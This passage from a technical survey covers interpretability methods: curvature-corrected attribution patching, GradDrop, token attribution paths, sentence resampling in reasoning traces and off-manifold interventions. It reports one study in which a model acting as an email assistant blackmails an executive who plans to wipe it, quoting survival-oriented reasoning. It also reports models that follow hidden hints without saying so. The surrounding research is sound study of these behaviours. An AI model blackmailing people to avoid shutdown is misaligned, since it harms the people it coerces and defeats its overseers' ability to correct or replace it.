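Curvature is the natural suspect in all of these comparisons, and Zhang and Wang built a correction by calculating its contribution. Treat the metric along the patch path as a function of one number, g(t) = M(a + td), with t running from 0 to 1. Its slope at the start, g′(0), is ∇M(a) · d, the attribution patching estimate. Its second derivative is g″(t) = dᵀH(a + td)d, where H is again the matrix of second derivatives, known as the Hessian. Integration by parts then gives the exact patch effect:

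M(a + d) − M(a) = g′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) g″(t) dt.

The integral is the error. It includes the factor 1 − t because a change in slope affects the rest of the path, so earlier changes count for more. If the curvature stays at its starting value, the integral equals ½ dᵀHd, since the integral of 1 − t is ½. If the curvature changes, the difference from this value is the remainder. When the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance, the remainder is at most L‖d‖³/6, where ‖d‖ is the length of the displacement.

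Computing H itself would be impractical, as a component with 1,000 numbers has a Hessian with a million entries. But the correction needs only the single number dᵀHd, which takes two backward passes:

1. Compute the gradient ∇M(a), keeping a record of the computation so that the gradient can itself be differentiated.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with d, holding d fixed, and differentiate the result with respect to a. This gives the vector Hd, called a Hessian-vector product.
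3. Take the dot product of Hd with d, halve it and add it to the original estimate.

For example, let M = a₁a₂, and patch (a₁, a₂) from (1, 2) to (4, 3), so that d = (3, 1). The gradient is (a₂, a₁), which is (2, 1) at the start, so the estimate is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The dot product of the gradient with d is 3a₂ + a₁, whose derivatives are (1, 3). The correction is half the dot product of (1, 3) with d, which is 6 / 2 = 3. Adding it to the estimate gives 10, the exact change in M, which rises from 2 to 12.

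Zhang and Wang also describe a shortcut that computes one product for all components at once and then reads off each component's share. These shares include interactions between components, which don't affect the result of patching one component alone. Suppose a₁ and a₂ in the example are separate components. Patching a₁ alone changes M by 6 and patching a₂ alone changes it by 1, and the plain estimates already match these values exactly. The shared product would add 1.5 to each estimate. Avoiding this error requires a separate product for every component, which removes most of the saving in computation. In their tests on a circuit-discovery benchmark, they computed the corrections for each edge separately.

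When the displacement is large, the curvature at the start may not represent the rest of the path well. The multi-step version splits the path into K equal steps, computes the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the corrected estimates. This divides the upper bound on the remainder by K², so using five steps makes it 25 times smaller. The method resembles integrated gradients but uses curvature as well as the gradient.

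The same product yields a reliability score,

R = |dᵀHd| / (2 |∇M(a) · d|),

which is the size of the correction relative to the size of the original estimate. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 suggests that the error may be as large as the estimate.

### Trying the correction on known curves

The sigmoid and threshold examples show how far to trust the score and the correction.

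| Function | Patch | Estimate | Score | After one correction step | Patch effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid | 6 to −2 | −0.020 | 4.0 | −0.098 | −0.878 |
| Sigmoid | −2 to 6 | 0.840 | 3.0 | 3.399 | 0.878 |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.498 |
| ReLU(x − 3) | 2 to 5 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 2 |
| GELU | −4 to 2 | −0.003 | 11 | −0.037 | 1.95 |

For the patch from 6 to −2, the score of about 4 clearly indicates a poor estimate, but one correction step brings the estimate to only a ninth of the true effect, because the sigmoid is so flat at 6 that its curvature there is also tiny. For the reverse patch, the original estimate is within 5% of the true effect, yet the score is still high, and the correction makes the estimate almost four times the true effect. For the patch from 0 to 6, the estimate is three times the true effect, but the score is 0 because the sigmoid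 has no curvature at 0, where it switches from bending upwards to bending downwards.

Below a ReLU's threshold, the slope and the Hessian are both exactly zero, so the correction is also zero and the score is zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang set the score to infinity whenever the estimate is zero, which draws attention to the component but also to components that truly have no effect. A GELU has a smoother threshold, but the correction pushes the estimate further in the wrong direction.

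More steps help. Five steps give −0.920 for the sigmoid patch from 6 to −2, and 1.8 for the ReLU. By their count, five steps take as much compute as ten gradients, because each step needs two backward passes. Ten evenly spaced gradients with no curvature correction give −0.833 for the sigmoid patch, which is about as accurate as the five-step estimate.

### The correction in language models

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task, with 35 to 280 prompts for each. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. For IOI, the counterfactual prompt swapped a name. For factual recall and year-range completion, it had a random token at a fixed position near the start. They measured effects on the log probability of the right answer. To calculate the error, they averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, then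 divided by the range of the exact effects. The table lists selected results as percentages.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
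| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run |

On GPT-2 IOI, five correction steps cut the error by more than four-fifths. On Pythia-410M IOI, one step doubled the error, much as one step made the sigmoid estimate from −2 to 6 worse. With matched compute, five correction steps and ten-point integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction was better on the other two.

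The large errors that remain on factual recall are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang ran integrated gradients along each head's own patch path, so with enough points the estimate must converge to the exact patch effect. Yet its error was almost the same as that of the five-step correction on all three factual tasks where they ran both. On Pythia-410M IOI, going from 10 points to 35 raised the error slightly, from 17.3% to 18.5%. Perhaps the metric changes so abruptly somewhere on the path that both methods step over the change. Or perhaps the estimates and the exact patches differed in some other respect, such as numerical precision, in which case the remaining error has little to do with curvature and extra steps won't remove it. Running several hundred points on a single head would help distinguish these explanations.

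Large gains in accuracy changed the overall ranking only slightly. On GPT-2 IOI, one correction step left a rank correlation over all 144 heads almost unchanged, at 0.567 compared with 0.568. The ranking improved near the top, where the corrected scores identified 100% of the 20 most important heads, up from 95%, partly by promoting L4H11, which attribution patching had badly underestimated.

### Downstream curvature and the neuron's own

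Zhang and Wang attribute the error in gradient estimates to the downstream network because a neuron's own curvature is almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the metric with respect to the neuron's input. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's, and a correction based only on the neuron's function produced errors above 750%.

For attention heads, the conclusion follows almost directly from the setup. Zhang and Wang patched the output of each head, which the head adds to the residual stream through a purely linear step, so any curvature must come after that step.

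Neurons are a different matter. If a neuron turns its input z into f(z), the chain rule gives the second derivative of the metric with respect to z as

M″ · f′(z)² + M′ · f″(z),

where M′ and M″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The neuron's own curvature, f″(z), contributes only after multiplication by M′, the slope of everything downstream. A comparison that uses f″(z) alone omits this factor, so it has the wrong scale and often the wrong sign. That could account for both the missing correlation and the 750% error.

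Their other measurements suggest that the neuron's own function strongly affects the error. The median error of attribution patching was 35.2% for neuron inputs and 4.3% for neuron outputs in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. The exact effect is the same either way, so most of the error for inputs must arise inside the neuron. This supports Kramár and colleagues' decision to score neurons by their outputs. It also means that where the error arises depends on which variable a researcher patches.

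In a smaller test on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang's own implementation of AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and one curvature correction reduced it to 1.0%.

### Using the reliability score

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its error was more than 50%. The score was above a threshold of 0.3 for 40% of the estimates. This group included 89% of the bad estimates (the recall), but only 36% of the estimates above the threshold were bad (the precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, and about 3% of those below the threshold. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is sound, despite exceptions like the sigmoid patch from 0 to 6, but a high score is much weaker evidence of a problem.

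The false-alarm rate also seems to vary a lot with the sample. In another of their analyses, the same threshold flagged only 7% of the components in the same model.

Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the components with high scores, and report that this captured 97% of the benefit on GPT-2 IOI with 28% of the computation. But the score contains dᵀHd, so anyone who has computed the score already has the correction. The score is more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly.

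Exact patching may be faster than correcting gradient estimates. In the October 2026 timings by Zhang and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B, five-step corrections for only 256 neurons took 169 seconds per layer on IOI, while patching every neuron exactly took 125 seconds. Exact patches need no backward pass, and a GPU can run many in a batch. On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches in batches of 16.

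### Effects that cancel

A gradient estimate can be badly wrong even when every nonlinearity is mild. A component affects the output directly, by adding to the residual stream that the final layer reads, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. The direct effect is measured with later components held fixed, while the total effect includes their response. If the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can be as large as the total effect.

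Suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of +1. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. This is a tenth of the true total, so the component drops down the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which forms part of AtP\*. For each of the model's L layers, they repeat the backward pass with the gradient through that layer set to zero, which removes every path through the layer from the estimate. They then combine the L estimates for each component:

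score = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ |estimate without layer ℓ|.

Taking absolute values stops the estimates from cancelling one another. The divisor is L − 1 because the estimate that drops the component's own layer is always zero.

If the component above is in layer 1 of a five-layer model and all of its indirect effect passes through layer 4, dropping layer 1 gives an estimate of 0. Dropping layer 2, 3 or 5 leaves the estimate at 0.1, and dropping layer 4 leaves only the direct effect of 10. The score is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 10 + 0.1) / 4, or about 2.6. In absolute terms, this is no closer than 0.1 to the true effect of 1, but it moves the component up the list of those to measure with an exact patch. GradDrop scores help choose which components to check but do not estimate effect size.

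Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B, using the prompt about Barcelona's country. They computed the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect for the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected. Two of the ratios were 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, so cancellation is a convincing explanation for both. The third neuron had no direct effect. Its indirect effects may have cancelled one another, but the ratio can't show whether they did.

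GradDrop requires as many as L extra backward passes for each prompt pair, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts. Effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on others, so the average absolute estimate is far from zero even without GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend leaving it out when averaging over many prompts.

### A limit on what the search has missed

None of these corrections guarantees that every important component will be near the top of the list. The statistical check that Kramár and colleagues pair with AtP\* puts a limit on the largest effect among the components that nobody has patched individually. In their tests, these were all the components outside the top 1,024. The check works as follows:

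1. Patch many random subsets of components, including each component with a small probability p.
2. For each low-ranked component, compare the subsets with and without it. If effects add up, the difference between the two averages estimates the component's own effect.
3. Choose a size θ. For each component, test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ, using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose variances may differ.
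4. Find the smallest θ at which the test rejects the hypothesis for every component.

If every test rejects, we can conclude with, for example, 99% confidence that no low-ranked component has an effect larger than θ. Running thousands of tests doesn't require a correction for multiple comparisons, because we can't draw this conclusion if even one test fails to reject.

The method's weakness is its assumption that effects are additive. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact in pairs, the estimate in step 2 is off by p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. A smaller p reduces this bias but requires more patches, since at p = 0.01 a given component appears in about 10 of every 1,000 subsets.

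The check takes the least compute for averages over many prompts, because each subset can use a different prompt pair. The limit then applies to the average effect, so a component with a large effect on a few prompts can still fall below it.

### Learning the error from a few exact patches

Exactly patching a component shows its true effect and the error in its estimate. Guided-AP, an October 2026 method from Zhang and colleagues, uses those errors to correct the estimates for components that have not been patched. It relies on the tendency of many estimates in a layer to be wrong in the same direction on a single prompt.

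With 256 exact patches per layer, Guided-AP uses 64 on a sample spread evenly from the smallest estimates to the largest, and the other 192 on the components with the largest estimates. It adds the median error in the sample to every estimate it hasn't checked. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual recall and 20% on subject-verb agreement, compared with patching only the components with the largest estimates for the same amount of time.

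The sample used to estimate the error has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the 256 largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the average error nearly doubled on IOI and rose by 80% on subject-verb agreement.

Adding the same amount to every unchecked estimate makes many small estimates slightly more accurate, but it leaves their order unchanged, so it does not move an important neuron with a near-zero estimate up the ranking. The median is also largely unaffected by rare large errors. On Gemma-2-9B, patching only the neurons with the largest estimates already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in each layer, so Guided-AP had little room to improve. Attribution patching was also already fairly accurate on this model, with a total error of 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect, though this measure is much less strict than one based on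 the top five heads.

Errors can also recur from one prompt to the next. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts for each task, then used each head's average error to correct its estimated average effect on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this cut the error in the averages by 75% to 79% without exact patches on the new prompts. Where the correction works, they project that it saves as much computation as the initial measurements used after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For analyses of fewer prompts, it is better to use the same computation to patch the largest estimates.

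The learned correction increased the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5. The method had measured each head mainly on prompts where the head's estimate was large, and the errors on those prompts were probably not representative of the head's errors on other prompts.

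## Discrete tokens

An activation can change by any amount, however small, but a word in a prompt can't. Each position in the prompt holds exactly one token from a fixed vocabulary, so "good" can be replaced with "bad" but not moved slightly towards it.

A gradient with respect to a token exists only because the network first replaces the token with a vector, its embedding, and the later steps would accept any other vector in its place. GPT-2 small's vocabulary occupies 50,257 isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, one for each token. The gradient at one of these points describes how the output would change if the embedding moved slightly, to a position that matches no token.

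### Swapping one token for another

To estimate the effect of a real change of word, multiply the gradient by the whole distance to another token. If L is the model's loss, e_v the embedding of the current token and e_w that of its replacement, the estimated change in loss is

∇L(e_v) · (e_w − e_v).

This is attribution patching applied to an embedding, though the formula is older. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to find character changes that make a text classifier fail. It represented each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, and subtracted the derivative for the old character from the derivative for the new one. For a model that looks up embeddings, this gives the same number as the formula above.

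The approximation is again appealing because it saves computation. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, notes that computing the effects exactly requires a forward pass for every possible token swap. A 20-token prompt to GPT-2 has about a million possible swaps.

These estimates can put the swaps in the wrong order. Suppose that each embedding is a single number, the current token is at 0, and the loss is

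L(e) = −e + e²/2.

The slope at 0 is −1, so the estimated changes in loss for candidate tokens at 1 and 4 are −1 and −4. The true changes are −0.5 and +4, so choosing the token with the lower estimate would raise the loss. The loss falls until e = 1 and then rises, but the slope at 0 doesn't indicate this change. A smaller step in the same direction may not be possible, because there may be no token at 0.1.

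Searching the whole vocabulary makes this worse. The estimate grows in proportion to distance, so the top-ranked tokens tend to be distant ones, where a linear estimate is least reliable. Picking the best of 50,000 estimates also favours those that overstate the improvement. Search methods therefore often use the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then run the model on each one and keep the one with the best actual loss. In the example, two forward passes are enough to reject the token at 4.

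Ebrahimi and colleagues instead computed a new gradient after each swap and added up the estimates. This accounts for how earlier swaps change later gradients, but each estimate still extrapolates across a full swap. Even a one-character edit can greatly change the model's internal representation of a word. When they changed "local" to "loral", the words closest to "loral" in that representation included "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest five. They chose such cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common these large changes are.

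### Paths through no word

Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole distance, which would fix the estimate in the example above. On text, it usually moves every word's embedding at once along a straight line from a baseline. The baseline may be a vector of zeros, the padding token that fills out short inputs, or the mask token that some models learn to replace with a missing word. Almost none of the points along this line match the embedding of any word.

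Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points are unreliable because training never covered them. Their method, DIG, builds a path that stays closer to real words:

1. Start from the embedding of the actual word and look up its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one neighbour as an anchor, preferring one that already lies roughly between the word and the baseline.
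3. Adjust any coordinate of the anchor that falls outside that range. The result is the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from the anchor, then multiply the gradient at each point by the step taken there and add up the results.

For example, take a word at (4, 2), a baseline at (0, 0), four steps and an anchor at (3, 5). The anchor's first coordinate is between 4 and 0, so DIG keeps it. The second is not between 2 and 0, so DIG replaces it with a value a quarter of the way from 2 to 0, which gives (3, 1.5).

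If only one word's embedding changes, completeness makes the exact integral the same along every path, so a detour through real words can change only the error from using too few points. When several words' embeddings change together, the path also determines how the total is divided among them. For example, if the output is the product of two one-number embeddings that both go from 0 to 1, the straight path gives each word ½, while changing the first word before the second gives the first 0 and the second 1.

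### Measured gains from discretised paths

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is how much the probability of the predicted class falls when the highest-scoring 20% of words are removed. For DistilBERT on SST2, a set of review sentences, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 with integrated gradients to 0.310 with DIG. They report that DIG beat the other methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

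It's less clear that closeness to real words caused the gain. DIG cut the average distance from the path to the nearest word by about a third in the DistilBERT test. But across all nine combinations, the correlation between this distance and another of the paper's performance scores averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. Choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary also produced about nine-tenths of DIG's gain on that score for DistilBERT on the IMDB reviews.

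The baseline mattered more than the path. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) repeated the tests with both the padding token and the mask token as the baseline. DIG beat integrated gradients on 25 of 27 scores with padding, but integrated gradients did better on 26 of 27 with the mask. The table gives comprehensiveness on SST2 for the padding baseline, then for the mask.

| Method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
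| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 → 0.445 | 0.227 → 0.405 | 0.235 → 0.345 |
| DIG | 0.310 → 0.384 | 0.249 → 0.263 | 0.292 → 0.287 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.466 → 0.473 | 0.398 → 0.440 | 0.393 → 0.392 |

The last row is Enguehard's method, which moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. It was usually the best because, as Enguehard's formula implies, a word's score before rescaling equals the change in output from masking that word. The tests also remove words, which favours a method that scores words by masking them. For a 25-word sentence with 50 points per word, the method needs 1,250 gradients to approximate these changes, while masking each word directly gives them exactly in 26 forward passes. Enguehard didn't include direct masking in the comparison.

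In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) present a later variant that spaces points evenly along the straight line and moves each one towards a nearby word. They report a comprehensiveness of 0.389 for DistilBERT on SST2, compared with 0.301 for DIG and 0.248 for integrated gradients. But this comparison changes the baseline as well as the path. Their method uses the mask, while their figures for integrated gradients on SST2 are identical to those that Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding, so the improvement may come largely from the mask. Enguehard reported an even higher figure, 0.445, for ordinary integrated gradients with the mask.

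Recent work gives little reason to prefer discretised paths. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, left DIG out of their comparison because they saw no consistent gain for RoBERTa in the original results, and they chose ordinary integrated gradients.

For models that generate text, even averaging gradients along the straight path may not help. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) scored the prompt tokens of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on two tasks. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the log probability of the correct next token fell. Integrated gradients with 20 points clearly beat a single gradient multiplied by the embedding in one of the 12 model-task combinations, was clearly worse in six, and was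 about equal in five.

The length of the gradient alone, with no displacement, did better than the gradient multiplied by the embedding in six combinations and worse in the other six. Liu and colleagues take results like these as evidence that local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for causal relevance. The results show that local sensitivity can pick out an influential group of tokens far better than chance. However, the comparison doesn't include exact ablation of each token, so it can't show how many influential tokens the gradients missed. It also didn't test a discretised path.

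*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that integrated gradients gave more credit to an irrelevant passage than to the one containing the answer in all four models tested. This is weak evidence, because HETA scores between 4.25 and 5.10 on the same test, although by the paper's own definition its score should not exceed 1.

Part of the difficulty is that most text generators have no natural baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an August 2026 paper, avoids this problem by using a model that learned to generate text by filling in masks, so a masked word is a familiar input. However, this training only justifies using the mask as an endpoint of the path, not using the blends of mask and word in between.

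A path through real words can still produce an implausible sentence. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, a November 2026 genetics paper, describes the same problem with DNA. Discretised paths give each genetic variant a valid value, but the combination may be one that nobody has. The paper therefore routes the path through genotypes from the training set.

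### Discrete output

The tokens a model writes are discrete too. The model turns its logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. Suppose it always picks the token with the highest logit, and the top two logits are 5.0 and 4.9. A patch that raises the second by 0.05 leaves the chosen token unchanged. A patch that raises it by 0.15 changes the chosen token, and the model then generates all later tokens from a different text.

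Random sampling makes the average behaviour smooth, because the probability of each possible response varies continuously with the logits, but any one response still changes in jumps. If a patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing each token choice, a 4,200-token response has only about a 1.5% chance of staying the same. Most of the changes may be harmless, such as a synonym, but one could lead the model towards a different answer. Two individual responses therefore provide little evidence about a patch's effect, which is better measured by the distribution of final answers over many samples.

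### Measuring the effect of a sentence

This matters most for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since it is natural to study that reasoning sentence by sentence. The December 2025 paper *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* converts token scores into sentence scores by averaging over every pair of tokens in two sentences. If the token scores are gradients, they are computed on a completed response, so they can capture how an early sentence affects the probability of the later words, but not what the model would have written if that sentence had been different.

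Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the total effect by letting the model write the rest again:

1. Cut the reasoning just before a sentence and sample 100 continuations, each with a final answer.
2. Keep the sentence and sample another 100 continuations.
3. From the first set, discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning, as judged by a separate embedding model.
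4. Compute the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers.

They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten maths problems that it solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had larger effects than those in which it recalled facts or did calculations.

An older method stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. That method ranked calculations highest because it gives a plan no time to take effect. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 needs. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, but the right answer is 19 because the first digit needs only three bits. When sentence 13 began a conversion to decimal, the share of continuations that reached the right answer rose sharply, but forcing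 an answer at that point showed none of this increase.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured each sentence's direct effects by blocking all attention to it while keeping the later text fixed. These effects had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with the resampling effects on later sentences, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation is low partly because of sampling noise and partly because the two interventions measure different things.

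Resampling needs a lot of computation and gives noisy results. The average response had 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence would total about 14,400. Even then, if an answer appears about half the time, the difference in its frequency between two sets of 100 has a standard error of seven percentage points, so effects below about 14 points are hard to distinguish from chance. Discarding similar sentences can leave fewer than ten continuations, which makes the estimate even noisier.

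### Hand-written edits

A quicker experiment is to insert a sentence written by a person and see whether the answer changes. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared such sentences with ones the model itself produced at the same point. In the test scenario, an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair. In some runs, the model decides to blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to pause. To get the model's own versions, they sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

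Hand-written sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model wrote in other contexts had little effect on the blackmail rate. The model's own sentences from the same context had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The immediate reactions differed less. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of hand-written sentences and 11.4% of its own, but it changed its plan about equally often, after 64.7% and 67.4% respectively.

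Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate the influence of reasoning, since the model may ignore or correct text that it wouldn't have written. The two kinds of sentence may also differ in content. A typical hand-written insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while one of the model's own was "However, that's speculative", which refers to the idea just before it. On maths problems, the pattern of immediate reactions reversed, with the model ignoring only 9.2% of hand-written insertions, compared with 32.3% of its own. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't influence the model.

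### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence may also have little effect because the model writes the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues resample from the point where it reappears, repeating until the idea no longer appears, and call the number of rounds the idea's resilience. They then recompute the sentence's importance using only continuations that contain nothing similar.

In the blackmail scenario, simple resampling gave all sentence types roughly similar importance. After the researchers removed restated ideas, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the outcome, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003.

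The high score for plans may partly follow from the definition. A continuation that never mentions anything like threatening to expose the affair is unlikely to end in blackmail, even if the original sentence had no influence. This would inflate a score, so it doesn't undermine the low score for self-preservation. But Macar and colleagues caution that their method is limited to the text, and that a model's internal state may not match what it writes.

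An influence can also be spread over so many sentences that deleting any one of them doesn't reveal it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences of this reasoning into a prompt with no hint, then sampled the rest 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual.

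## Interventions that produce unnatural internal states

An exact patch has no approximation error, but it can still mislead. It gives the effect of putting the network in a particular internal state, and there may be no input that produces that state. Suppose that two components, x₁ and x₂, always have equal values on real data, and the output is

f = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂).

The second term is always zero on real data, so an input that raises both components by 1 raises the output by 1. Patching x₁ alone from 0 to 1 raises the output by 101, and the gradient with respect to x₁ is also 101. The two measures agree because f is linear, so comparing them would not reveal a problem. But both describe what happens when x₁ differs from x₂, and on real data x₁ and x₂ are always equal.

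Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how a patch that creates an unnatural state can look like a successful experiment. In their example, a layer computes y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ equals h₂ on every input, so only h₃ and h₄ affect y in practice. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which also gives y = −1. The patch reproduces the second state's output, although h₃ and h₄ haven't changed. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, but say it could arise if a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

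### When patching leaves the natural states

Researchers often call the set of states that natural inputs produce the manifold, and describe any state outside it as off-manifold. Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates always stays inside this set only under a strict condition. Let S be the set, and let Iᵢ be all the values that coordinate i takes within it. Every patch between two states in S gives another state in S if and only if

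S = I₁ × I₂ × … × Iₙ,

which means that every combination of the coordinates' values occurs naturally.

If every combination of coordinate values occurs in S, a patch can only produce one of those combinations, so the result stays in S. Conversely, suppose every patch stays in S, and let t₁, …, tₙ be any combination of these values. For each i, some state in S has tᵢ as its i-th coordinate. We start with the state that has t₁, copy in t₂ from the state that has it, then t₃, and so on through tₙ. Each step is a patch, so the final state, (t₁, …, tₙ), is in S.

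Most shapes fail this condition. A disc of radius r around zero contains (r, 0) and (0, r), but taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. The line x₁ = x₂ also fails, because patching one coordinate from any point on the line into a different point on it gives a point off the line.

The theorem guarantees that some patches leave the set, but not that a particular patch does, or that leaving matters. Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered states in Llama-based language models, using three common interventions. For each intervention, the distribution of altered states was further from the natural distribution than a comparison sample of natural states was. They note that this doesn't by itself invalidate the methods.

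### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Ablation damages a network in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts false information, so later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive a contradictory combination of information unlike any in training. An ablation meant to measure what a component contributes should cause as little spoofing as possible.

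The usual methods all cause spoofing in the example with x₁ = x₂. Suppose both values are 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half. The table gives the output f after ablating x₁ alone.

| Replacement for x₁ | Output when x₂ = 1 | Output when x₂ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Zero | −100 | −300 |
| Mean, 2 | 102 | −98 |
| Resample, 1 or 3 | 1 or 203 | −199 or 3 |

Zero is outside the range of x₁, so it causes the largest errors. The mean is within the range, but x₁ never takes that value. Resampling always inserts an actual value of x₁, but half the time it conflicts with x₂.

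Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component with the constant that changes the model's outputs least, on average over the task. They find this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. The best constant contains no information about the particular input, so they attribute any extra damage from other methods to spoofing.

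They measured this damage in GPT-2 small on the task of naming who receives an object. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation. By their definition, most of the damage from the usual methods was therefore spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from patching with matched counterfactual prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907.

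However, optimal ablation doesn't guarantee a natural state. In the table's example, the constant that minimises squared error is 2, the same as the mean, and the outputs are still wrong by 101. No constant can match x₂ on both kinds of input. Gradient descent may also converge to a value that the component never takes, since it minimises only the loss.

Mean ablation can fail in the opposite way, by leaving too much information in place. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, studied flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 604 classes of connection between cell types. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's response to moving patterns, while replacing the current in every other connection with its average over the same pattern. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only three of those sets contained a path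 from the light-sensing cells to the output. The averages carried information about the pattern, so Dhawan computed them from other patterns in the main tests.

### Gradient scores for different replacements

Each replacement value puts the network in a different state, so its effect needs its own gradient-based estimate. Suppose two connections both have a slope of 2. The first carries a current of 10 and has a mean current of 9.9, while the second carries a current of 1 and has a mean of −1. Setting the currents to zero has an estimated effect of −20 for the first connection and −2 for the second. Setting them to their means has estimated effects of −0.2 and −4, so the second connection now has the larger effect in magnitude.

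Dhawan tested how much this matters by measuring the exact effect of replacing each of the 604 connections in ten trained versions of flyvis. The gradient estimates came from edge attribution patching. The last column gives the share of the 20 most important connections that were also in the top 20 by gradient estimate.

| Estimate built for | Replacement actually used | Rank correlation | Top 20 found |
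| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 50% |
| Zero | Mean from other patterns | 0.13 | 49% |
| Mean from other patterns | Mean from other patterns | 0.87 | 66% |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.12 | 48% |
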